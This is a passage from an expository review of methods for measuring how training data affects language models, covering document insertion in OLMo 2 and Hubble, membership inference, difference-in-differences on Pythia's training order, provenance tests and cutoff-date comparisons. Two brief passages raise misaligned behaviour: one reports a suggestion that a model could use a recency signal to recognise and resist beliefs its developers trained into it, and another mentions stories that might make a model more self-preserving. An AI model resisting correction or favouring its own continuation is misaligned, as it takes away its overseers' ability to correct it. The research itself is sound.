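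|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 | 0.0232 | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 | about 0.018 | 8.5% to 12.7% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 | 0.0251 | 52.0% |

An inserted StackExchange post gained about 0.032 in total, less than a held-out arXiv paper did. A threshold high enough to exclude held-out arXiv papers therefore misses most of the inserted posts. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack identified 16.5% of members overall. Adjusting each document's score for the noise in its tokens raised this to 31.4%. The attack still identified only 12.5% of the arXiv papers, because their gains varied so much.

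The rarer members are, the less a positive result means. If $p$ is the share of members among the texts under test, the share of flagged texts that really are members is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. At rates of 3.8% and 1%, 79% of flagged texts are members if half of all candidates are. If only 0.2% are, more than 99 out of 100 flagged texts are false alarms.

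These figures also assume access to the counterfactual model, which no outsider investigating a commercial model has. A model that AI2 trained with the same recipe but another seed was nearly as good a reference, with an AUC of 0.745. Using the checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference gave an AUC of 0.603. Without a reference, log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.519 and the best attack had 0.566. Min-K%, a common attack that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, had an AUC of 0.527 here, compared with an average of 0.66 on *OLMo-Detect*, which did not match texts on difficulty. Part of that higher score may therefore reflect which texts are easy to predict, although the two tests also cover different models and stages.

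Groups of documents are much easier to detect. The effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the uncertainty to $0.0309/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.0086$, so the expected effect of 0.0221 is about 2.6 times as large. A test on 13 pairs would detect the insertion about 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reaching the same detection rate would take 14 pairs with the model trained on another seed, and 87 with the earlier checkpoint. A publisher can't run this test with 13 of its books alone, because it also needs comparable texts that were definitely not in the corpus.

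A gain in likelihood also depends partly on the exact form of the text. For some papers, the team inserted text derived from the LaTeX source. When they tested the model on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers, the effect was about 35% as large, with an interval of 10% to 53%. A likelihood gain on one version of a paper is therefore an uncertain measure of how much of the paper's content the model learned.

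The experiment covers only one model, with a billion parameters, and one stage of training. Banaei and colleagues chose the basic score in advance, but the group tests, the thresholds for each source, and the analyses of timing and post-training were exploratory.

### Gains in documents left out of the run

The gain of 0.0421 on held-out arXiv papers is spillover, and it is almost twice the effect of inserting a paper. arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the model probably became better at predicting such papers in general. Among the smaller sources, however, the spillover did not follow the number of inserted tokens.

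Technical differences between the runs could have caused some of the shift, since the Stockholm team used fewer processors and a different implementation of part of the model. But two of AI2's runs, which used different seeds and different numbers of processors, differed by an average of only 0.0001 nats per token on text that neither had trained on. The inserted papers are therefore the more likely cause.

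The comparison texts have to come from the same source as the texts suspected of being in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Spillover also limits what $\hat\tau$ measures. The team inserted thousands of documents together, so 0.0221 is the average advantage of an inserted document over its partner in a run that contained all the others. It isn't the effect of adding one document to an otherwise unchanged corpus, and it excludes any effect the inserted documents had on how the model handled other texts. Spillover must be removed to determine whether a model trained on a particular paper, but it may account for most of the change that a body of literature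 made to the model's behaviour.

### More copies and larger corpora

In the OLMo 2 experiment, doubling the number of copies of an arXiv paper roughly doubled the effect on its log-likelihood. One, two, four, eight, 16 and 32 copies raised the paper's log-likelihood, relative to its partner, by 0.023, 0.040, 0.080, 0.159, 0.328 and 0.726 nats per token. The share of inserted papers identified at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14%, 41% and 79% for two, four and eight. These shares are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. Packing four copies into 1% of the training stage made little difference to the average effect, which was 0.076 nats per token for the 60 pairs tested.

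The number of copies also matters when texts are inserted throughout pretraining. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The standard model in each pair used ordinary web text, and the perturbed model used the same text with book passages, biographies and benchmark questions added. Each passage, biography or question was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the largest model, log-likelihood alone separated inserted biographies from those left out with an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.65 after four, 0.90 after 16 and nearly 1 after 64.

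A given number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled inserted texts less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. The larger models also needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. A statement such as "the model needs 16 copies to memorise a text" therefore holds only for a particular model and corpus.

The Hubble models also show that memorising a question can help a model answer that exact question without helping it answer others. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions in three of the benchmarks. Accuracy improved little or not at all on questions from the same benchmarks that the researchers had left out. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or blank refers to, the models did worse on some questions they had trained on than on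 new ones if the format changed. For questions inserted in multiple-choice form, accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank version fell as the number of copies rose.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers use random insertion to correct inflated benchmark scores. A developer would insert some test questions on purpose and use them to learn how an attack's score relates to the probability $c$ that a question was in the training data. A second predictor estimates the probability $q$ that the model would have answered the question correctly without having trained on it. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for the question is

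$$c\,q + (1-c)\,y$$

For a correct answer with $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, the corrected score is 0.52 instead of 1. Dropping suspicious questions would bias the result if, for example, the hard questions were the ones that had leaked. Wei and colleagues tested the method on Hubble, where the standard model provides the true score, and found that ten inserted examples can be enough to calibrate a simple estimate of $c$.

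When the Hubble researchers used the standard model as a reference, the AUC for questions inserted once was only 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.767 for OLMo 2. The texts and models differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that most Hubble insertions came well before the end of a 500-billion-token run, while the OLMo 2 insertions all fell within the last 50 billion tokens.

The number of copies also matters less if the model doesn't have to store the text to predict it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite draft emails into versions that ended in a four-digit code. Artificial records like these, which contain a known secret, are called canaries. When the draft contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it later without the draft, even after many repetitions. When the draft left out the code, the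 model had to learn which code belonged to which email, and recall could become reliable.

### Early and late exposures

The time of insertion seems to matter very little in the final OLMo 2 model. Over the first 90% of the stage, inserting a document 1,000 updates later was associated with an effect only 0.0004 nats per token larger. This could suggest that the model forgot almost nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

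The intermediate checkpoints rule this out. Banaei and colleagues scored the documents under 24 checkpoints of each run. A document's effect was close to zero until its insertion, jumped at the next checkpoint, and then declined. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token on average, and 21% of that remained at the end of the run. For those inserted after update 20,000, the peak was only 0.0217, but 82% remained. Multiplying the peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases.

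The learning rate fell linearly to zero over the stage. Documents inserted early therefore changed the parameters more, but more of each change was then overwritten, because more training followed and at higher learning rates. These two effects nearly cancelled out, but they might not with a different schedule. The true losses were probably greater than measured, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 500 updates later on average, when the model had already forgotten part of the document.

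Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, isolated the effect of a single exposure. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, with eight seeds for each of four conditions. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. At that step, except in the control runs, the researchers replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with one containing a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, each of the two passages in ordinary prose was about 0.04 nats per token more probable under the models that had trained on it than under those that had received the other passage. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage. However, the smallest differences they could reliably have detected were 0.025 and 0.079 nats per token, so they could have missed an effect as large as the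 0.0221 in OLMo 2.

Their models ended training with different parameters from the matching control run. The distance between them was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. A text can thus leave a lasting change in a model's parameters without any detectable effect on how well the model predicts that text.

Other insertion studies found that late exposures have more effect. Wei and colleagues trained six Hubble models that received the inserted texts only during one half or one quarter of pretraining. The model that received them only in the first quarter did not recall them at the end of training, while the one that received them only in the last quarter recalled more than a model that had received them throughout. The insertions were equally concentrated in both quarters, so spacing cannot explain this difference. In the fine-tuning experiments of Schwarzschild and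 colleagues, a few very late copies could have more effect than many early ones.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) also found that late text left a stronger trace. While training a version of OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens, they added random noise to the numerical representation of some texts. They later tested for traces of that noise, which were easier to detect for texts from late in the run. Their learning-rate schedule may explain why the result differs from that of Banaei and colleagues. For the first 90% of the run, they followed the original schedule for a run of 4 trillion tokens, so the learning rate probably fell very little before they reduced it to zero over the last 10%. Early texts would then not have changed the model more than later ones did, and their effects would have had more time to fade.

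*Apertus* (2025) provides weak evidence, by contrast, that early texts have an advantage. The developers inserted book passages up to 128 times while pretraining the open Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to be remembered better than those from the next 3 trillion. But the developers used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss to prevent word-for-word recall, and the models reproduced inserted passages no better than unrelated ones, so there was little recall to compare.

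The effect in OLMo 2 persisted through post-training. Banaei and colleagues applied the official recipe to both models, with the same data, order and seeds. The average effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after training on example answers, rose to 90% after preference optimisation, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. The effects on individual pairs changed more, and their values before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. These figures come from scoring the raw documents, so they don't show whether the model would use or repeat the content in a conversation.

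### Many experiments in one run

Inserting documents for several experiments into one training run spreads its cost. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in a single run, including tests of memorisation, fictional knowledge and hidden triggers, and changed 1.8% of the tokens in total. The model scored 55.15% on benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, compared with 55.51% for the original OLMo 2 model at the same point. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work and reached the same broad conclusions. In one of these, inserting four copies of a set of benchmark questions raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and inserting 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

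Combining experiments is safe only if they don't affect each other. If $Y_i^{S}$ is the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that contains the set of experiments $S$, independence requires

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every set $T$ of other experiments, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Checking every combination would require far too many runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took one checkpoint, trained it briefly on the data of one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. For standard benchmarks, this test found clear interactions. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions, for example, raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. It found none between the ten experiments, although it was unsuitable for one of them. A short test at one checkpoint could also miss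 interactions that build up over a full run.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the apparent effect of inserting a text can depend on what else is inserted. In one fine-tuning run, they inserted codes between 2 and 64 times. The model ranked the codes that had appeared only twice well above chance among all 10,000 possible codes. When every inserted code appeared just twice, the ranking was no better than chance. From the first run alone, one would have concluded that two copies were enough to leave a measurable trace. The runs also differed in the total number of insertions, so it isn't clear whether the difference came from the other codes being repeated more often or from the total amount of such text.

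By contrast, Wei and colleagues found little interaction between different kinds of inserted text. They trained three more Hubble models, each with only one kind (copyright, privacy or benchmark). On its own kind of text, each model behaved much like the one trained with all three. The results may differ because these three kinds of text had little in common, while the emails all had the same format and taught the same task. The comparison would not have detected interactions within one kind of text, such as between two biographies.

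The arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 run fail the independence condition, since inserting some of them raised the likelihood of others. The estimate for inserted papers is still valid only because this indirect effect was the same, on average, for their held-out partners.

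## Using the order of training as a natural experiment

Inserting documents at random requires a new training run, or at least a new stage of training. But most developers shuffle their corpus, so the point at which a model first processes each text is already random. Anyone who has the shuffled order and a series of checkpoints can use this as a natural experiment without training a model.

If a run makes a single pass through its data, the model trains on a text in batch 60,000 only once, at step 60,000. Before then, the text can serve as a control for texts in earlier batches. Developers usually also hold back some validation text, which the model never trains on. An ordinary run is therefore a staggered-exposure design, in which the model trains on each batch at a different, known step.

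Economists use such designs to study policies that states adopt one after another. Callaway and Sant'Anna developed a method for these designs in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018; final version 2021) and applied it to minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States. States choose when to raise their minimum wage, so early and late adopters may differ in ways that also affect employment, whereas early and late batches of a shuffled corpus differ only by chance.

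### From one difference to two

Lesci and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2024. With $g$ again for the step at which the model trains on a batch (the treatment step) and $c$ for the checkpoint at which they measure the result, they estimate the average effect over all texts in the batch:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g]$$

where $G(x)$ is the step at which the run used text $x$. For a single text, there is no good way to guess the counterfactual second term, because texts differ so much in how predictable they are. For the average of a batch, held-out text can stand in.

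The simplest estimator compares the two groups at the same checkpoint. With $\bar Y_c(g)$ for the average log-likelihood of the batch and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ for that of the held-out text, it is

$$\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_c(\infty)$$

This estimate is correct on average if both groups are random draws from the same pool. That assumption can fail if, for instance, the developer removes near-duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. The estimate is also noisy, because a batch contains a limited number of texts and a few unusually easy ones can raise its average.

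The **difference-in-differences** estimator instead compares how much each group changed since the last checkpoint before the exposure:

$$\left(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Suppose the texts in a batch have an average log-likelihood of −3.00 nats per token just before the model trains on them and −2.70 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, held-out text goes from −3.02 to −2.80. The held-out text improved by 0.22 although the model never trained on it, so 0.22 of the batch's 0.30 gain is maturation and the remaining 0.08 is the effect of exposure. Someone who looked only at the exposed text would overestimate the effect almost fourfold. Comparing the batch with the held-out text only at the later checkpoint would give 0.10, which includes the 0.02 by which the batch was easier from the start.

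The estimator relies on two assumptions. The first, **parallel trends**, is that without the exposure, the batch would have improved by as much as the held-out text did. In the example, it would have gone from −3.00 to −2.78. This is a weaker requirement than random draws from the same pool, because the two groups may start at different levels. Nobody can observe what the batch would have done without the exposure, and Callaway and Sant'Anna call the assumption "fundamentally untestable". But researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the exposure. In the minimum-wage study, such a check gave evidence against the assumption even after adjustment for differences between the places compared. A training run provides plenty of data for this check, since a batch from step 60,000 is still unexposed at many earlier checkpoints.

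The second assumption is **no anticipation**, meaning that the exposure has no effect before it happens. A text can't affect a model that hasn't processed it, so this should hold unless the run contains an earlier copy of the text.

Subtracting the starting values also reduces noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of log-likelihood between texts, $n$ the number of texts in a group, and $\rho$ the correlation between a text's log-likelihood before and after. Each group contributes $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the simple difference and $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$ to that of the difference-in-differences, which is smaller if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Texts that are hard to predict at one checkpoint are usually hard at the next, so $\rho$ should be high. If $\rho$ is 0.99, the variance of the difference-in-differences is a fiftieth of that of the simple difference.

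### The Pythia results

Lesci and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models trained on the deduplicated version of the Pile, a collection of English documents, in batches of 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens each. Training took 143,000 steps, or about one and a half passes over the data. The main analysis stops at step 95,000, where the first pass ends.

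The available checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers grouped together the thousand batches between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and 2,000 from the validation data, and scored all of them at 96 checkpoints. This gives more than 4,500 combinations of treatment step and later checkpoint. With so many estimates, some would look significant by chance, so they used the simultaneous confidence intervals of Callaway and Sant'Anna, which account for all the estimates together.

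They name the effect according to when they measure it. Instantaneous memorisation is the effect at the step of the exposure ($c = g$), persistent memorisation is the effect at any later checkpoint ($c > g$), and residual memorisation is what remains at the end of training. "Memorisation" here means any gain in likelihood caused by the exposure, and does not imply that the model can recite the text.

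Instantaneous memorisation was stronger early in training and fell roughly in line with the learning rate. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, a 2025 paper on which emails a model would reproduce, used a much stricter measure and also found more immediate memorisation near the beginning of training than later.

Persistent memorisation depended strongly on model size. Lesci and colleagues detected none in the 70-million-parameter model, and larger models retained more. On average, the effect declined for about 25,000 steps and then levelled off.

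They show the size of these effects only in plots. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes their plot for one group of texts in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect jumped to around 0.06 after the exposure at about step 60,000, then settled at 0.015 to 0.02, a loss of at least two thirds. Their paper defines the measure as the log-likelihood of a whole sequence. But a change of 0.06 in a sum over 2,000 tokens would be too small to detect given the variation between 100 sequences, so the plotted values are probably averages per token. That would put them in the same range as the effects of inserted documents in OLMo 2.

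Residual memorisation was strongest for the last texts of the first pass, and for many earlier groups it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues attribute both patterns to the falling learning rate, which also shaped the effects of inserted documents in OLMo 2. They conclude that developers who need a text but don't want the model to memorise it should place it early.

That advice may not apply to other training schedules. At step 95,000, a third of the Pythia run remained, so the learning rate had not fallen to its final level. In the OLMo 2 stage, where the learning rate fell to zero, a document's position barely mattered in the final model. Position, learning rate and the model's ability also change together within a single run, so separating their effects would take runs with different schedules.

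The memorisation profiles, which show the effect for every combination of $g$ and $c$, looked similar across model sizes. For example, the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's quite well. This could let developers estimate memorisation in a large model before training it. But all Pythia sizes trained on the same texts in the same order, so some of the similarity may come from the particular texts sampled.

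The choice of measure may explain why an earlier analysis found no effect of position. The developers of Pythia reported in 2023 that the sequences their models could recite were spread evenly over the training order. Potts thinks their strict criterion for recitation hid the effect. Similarly, most instantaneous memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared when Lesci and colleagues measured it by how often the model's top guess for the next token was right.

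In the invented case of the shutdown stories, the method could show how much of their wording the model had learned and retained, but not whether the stories made the model more self-preserving, because a test question about shutdown has no treatment step of its own.

### What breaks the comparison

The design depends on shuffling the training data. Some developers instead use a curriculum, which orders text from easy to hard, for example. Early and late batches then contain different kinds of text, and the model may stop improving on easy text long before it stops improving on hard text, which violates the parallel trends assumption. Sorting by one property usually sorts by others too. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text sorted by linguistic difficulty and notes that this also changed when text from each source in the Pile appeared. Its experiments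 therefore cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of source.

Order can also change the whole model, which a comparison within one run cannot detect. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on text in curriculum order performed better than models trained on the same text in shuffled order. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes a primacy bias, in which early exposure to one kind of data changes how well a network can later fit another kind. Such an effect would raise or lower the likelihood of exposed and held-out text alike, so the second subtraction would remove it. Measuring it requires several runs with different orders.

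Duplicates in either group make the estimate too small. If a tenth of the held-out texts have a copy in the batch under study, the held-out group receives a tenth of the effect, and the estimate comes out at 0.072 instead of 0.08. If the exposed texts have copies earlier in the run, part of their gain comes before $g$, and the estimate excludes that part. The second pass in Pythia causes a milder version of this problem, because it uses the same documents but cuts them into different sequences.

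Spillover limits what the estimate means, as it does with inserted documents. In the worked example, the batch may have contributed to the 0.22 nats subtracted as maturation. The remaining 0.08 measures only what the model learned about these particular texts. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* describes an extreme case in which a model became able to reproduce emails after a training step that did not include them.

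Widely spaced checkpoints miss the peak of a text's effect. Potts shows a plot by Jing Huang of the loss after OLMo 2 7B trained once on an inserted text. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 nats per token within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. In a comparison run without the text, it stayed near 2.74. The delay probably comes from the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates. The common optimiser Adam averages each gradient with recent ones, so a text keeps influencing updates for some steps after its batch. As in OLMo 2, the first available Pythia checkpoint came about 500 steps after an average exposure, so the "instantaneous" effects that Lesci and colleagues report miss this peak.

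Texts that the model has already trained on make poor controls, because the effects of that training are still changing. Suppose maturation raises the log-likelihood of all text by 0.10 nats per token between two checkpoints, and training on a new batch between them adds another 0.05 for that batch. The model also partly forgets an older batch, which loses 0.06 and so gains only 0.04 overall. With the older batch as the control, the estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, more than twice the true value of 0.05. If the effect on the older batch had instead grown by 0.10, perhaps because the run repeated it, the estimate would be 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, which would wrongly suggest that training on a text makes the model worse at predicting it.

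Economists made this mistake for years without noticing, because a standard regression makes such comparisons implicitly. It estimates a single average effect while adjusting for each group and period. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths as its example, explains that this estimate can be positive even if every true effect is negative. According to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), groups that adopted the treatment early are the most likely to distort the estimate.

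Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating the effect separately for each group and period, using only never-treated or not-yet-treated groups as controls. At a given checkpoint in a training run, the batches not yet seen are suitable controls. They may be better than a validation set, since they come from the same shuffle as the batches already seen. But none are left at the end of the pass, so estimating residual memorisation requires held-out text.

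Finally, the record of the training order has to be correct. Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published order. A later study of a different problem found the likely reason.

### Traces of the order in a finished model

If a model memorises texts from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones, its likelihoods contain a faint record of the training order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing.

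In their scenario, Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model is a modified copy of it. She proceeds as follows:

1. Sample texts from her training data and note the step $t_i$ at which her run used each text $x_i$.
2. Obtain the log-likelihood of each text under Bob's model, $\log \mu_B(x_i)$.
3. Subtract its log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, $\log \mu_0(x_i)$, to remove much of the variation in difficulty.
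4. Rank the texts by the result and by training step, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, her shuffled order is random with respect to the likelihoods his model assigns to the texts. The expected correlation is then zero, whatever the texts are about, and Alice can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce a correlation as high as the one she found. This holds even if Bob trained on the same corpus, as long as he shuffled it independently.

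The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but Alice can make up for this with more texts. For a small correlation $\rho$ among $n$ texts, the test statistic is about $\rho\sqrt{n}$. With ten thousand texts, a correlation of 0.01 gives a statistic of 1, which chance alone would exceed about one time in six. With a million texts, the same correlation gives a statistic of 10, which practically never happens by chance.

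Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models for a correlation with the training order of the original model. In all but six cases, the p-value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance) was at most one in a hundred million. For three of the models that were hardest to identify, the fine-tuning that hid their origin had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

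The original Pythia models provide a good control because the developers trained two versions of most sizes on almost the same texts in different orders. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the full Pile had a p-value of about $10^{-184}$ when tested against its own order and 0.95 against the order of its deduplicated counterpart, so shared content cannot explain the match. The same test suggests that the developers mislabelled the model that Lesci and colleagues left out. This 2.8-billion-parameter model was published as "deduplicated", but it had a p-value of 0.91 against the deduplicated order and about $10^{-60}$ against the order of the full Pile.

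The traces also last through further training. One OLMo model still showed the order in which it saw data on its first pass after training on another 544 billion tokens. Potts shows the same pattern in whole batches. At step 80,000, a Pythia model best predicted the text it had trained on at step 75,000, followed by text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000.

This is strong evidence that the time at which a model sees a text has a lasting effect on the model, but the effect appears only on average over many texts. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that training order accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank, which is too little to tell when the model saw any single text. The test also doesn't measure whether a text affected the model's behaviour. It doesn't easily detect distillation either, in which Bob trains his own model on the output of Alice's. In pilot experiments that Potts mentions,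 the test detected distillation only when Bob's model had trained on enormous amounts of that output.

Another experiment by Kuditipudi and colleagues comes closer to behaviour because it tests text that a model writes. For the final pretraining stage of OLMo 2, AI2 had trained three versions of the model on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. The researchers had one version write 640 tokens, then tested whether that version gave the text an unusually high probability compared with the other two. The median p-value was about 0.006 for the one-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the seven-billion-parameter models, although results varied widely between samples.

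So models that learned the same content in a different order write measurably different text, though the differences could be too small for any reader to notice. It is also unclear how much the order contributes to these differences, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that even repeated runs with the same data in the same order produce different models. Training a fourth model on one of the same three orders would help to settle this.

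### Recency in a model's activations

Researchers can look for traces of training order in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) as well as in the likelihoods it outputs. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on six sets of questions and answers, one after the other. The questions were about famous people, each of whom appeared in only one set. The researchers replaced the people's names with random aliases so that the model could not rely on what it already knew.

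They then asked the finished model a new kind of question about each alias and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six sets lay roughly on a line, in the order of training. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell people in the first set from people in the last. It was more than 90% accurate on people left out of its own training data. Probes trained to distinguish neighbouring sets were less accurate, especially for sets from early in training.

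When the researchers trained the model on one of the sets again, the average for that set moved to the most recent end of the line. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five moved its average in the same direction, so the position on the line reflects the amount of exposure as well as its timing. After 30 further passes over all six sets mixed together, the probe still reached about 63%, although no set was more recent than another by then. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not fully explain this.

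The experiments ruled out several simple explanations for the signal. When the model trained on mixed data from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. Matching the sets on the size of the activations or the model's confidence made little difference at most positions in the text. The learning rate was constant, so the signal does not depend on a falling learning rate, though a falling rate might explain part of the recency effect in Pythia.

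The result applies much more to groups of related facts than to single training texts. In a separate experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions in each. The probe correctly identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not identify the stage at all. Shuffled pretraining resembles this experiment more than the main one, because it spreads the texts about a person over the whole run, so it is doubtful that a probe could date individual pretraining texts. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning on artificial data, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

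A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test whether the model could use it, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had been trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time for aliases that had not appeared in this fine-tuning. They suggest that a model might use such a signal to recognise, and perhaps resist, beliefs that developers had recently trained into it, but they do not claim that any model uses the signal without being trained to.

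## Using training cutoff dates as a natural experiment

Developers of commercial models usually announce a training cutoff date. Text published before that date may have been in the training data, but text published later should not have been. If a model does much better on material from just before the cutoff than on similar material from just after it, exposure to the earlier material during training is a plausible reason. Anyone who can query the model can make this comparison, whereas comparing texts within a training run requires the order of the training data and a series of checkpoints, which these developers do not publish.

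A training cutoff is a weaker natural experiment than a shuffled training order, because texts from before and after the cutoff always differ in age and can differ in many other ways.

### Looking for a jump

**Regression discontinuity** is one way to deal with the difference in age. Economists use this design when a rule treats cases on one side of a threshold differently, as when a university gives scholarships to applicants who score at least 80 on a test. Applicants with 79 and 81 points are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later grades is probably due to the scholarship. Researchers fit a trend on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two trends at the threshold.

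Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, apply this to models that forecast events. Let $g$ be the time from the cutoff to the day a question's answer became known, with negative values for questions settled before the cutoff. If $m(g)$ is the model's average error on such questions, the jump is

$$J = \lim_{g \downarrow 0} m(g) - \lim_{g \uparrow 0} m(g)$$

The jump at the cutoff is the error just after it minus the error just before it. Suppose the error rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.14 over the year before the cutoff, and from 0.17 to 0.21 over the year after. The averages for the two years differ by 0.07, but the jump is only 0.03. The other 0.04 comes from a gradual trend unrelated to the cutoff.

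The design assumes that without exposure, the error would have changed smoothly at the cutoff. It also measures the effect of exposure only at the cutoff, where it may be much smaller than for older material because people have written little about a recent event by the time a developer collects training data.

### Programming problems before and after September 2021

Early studies compared whole periods instead of looking for a jump. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), later published as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, for which OpenAI gave a cutoff of September 2021. The problems came from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles. Both had published new problems for more than a decade.

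If the models had memorised problems, they should do better on the ones that appeared often on the web. As a rough measure of the dose, Roberts and colleagues counted how often public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, mentioned each problem's title or number. Their regression had the form

$$\text{pass rate} \sim (\text{difficulty} + \text{GitHub presence}) \times \text{after cutoff}$$

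where the pass rate is the share of a problem's test cases that the model's answer passed. The multiplication allows difficulty and GitHub presence to have one relationship with the pass rate before the cutoff and another after it. The table shows by what factor the odds of passing a test case changed with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count. A factor of 1 means no relationship, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

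| Model and site | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | No problems solved |

The relationship on Codeforces was weak, since multiplying the odds of passing by 1.045 would raise a pass rate of 50% to only 51.1%. But it disappeared after the cutoff, which suggests that it didn't arise simply because GitHub users preferred to post easy problems. If it had, GPT-4 should also have done better on the more popular of the later problems.

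Some details fit less well. The later problems had been public for less than two years, so their GitHub counts may not measure popularity in the same way. The regression treats every test case as an independent trial, but test cases for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow. And when Roberts and colleagues asked the models to recall a problem's title from its number, GitHub presence made no difference, even for problems released before the cutoff.

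Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* that GPT-4 solved 81.4% of easy Codeforces problems from before October 2021 but only 11.7% of later ones. On problems of medium difficulty, its pass rate fell from 43.7% to zero.

Later problems may simply be harder. Codeforces rates difficulty by how well contestants did, so an "easy" rating should mean roughly the same thing over time for people, but it may not for models. Roberts and colleagues found at least one change in the problems, a rise in the median length of the inputs in the public test cases from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it.

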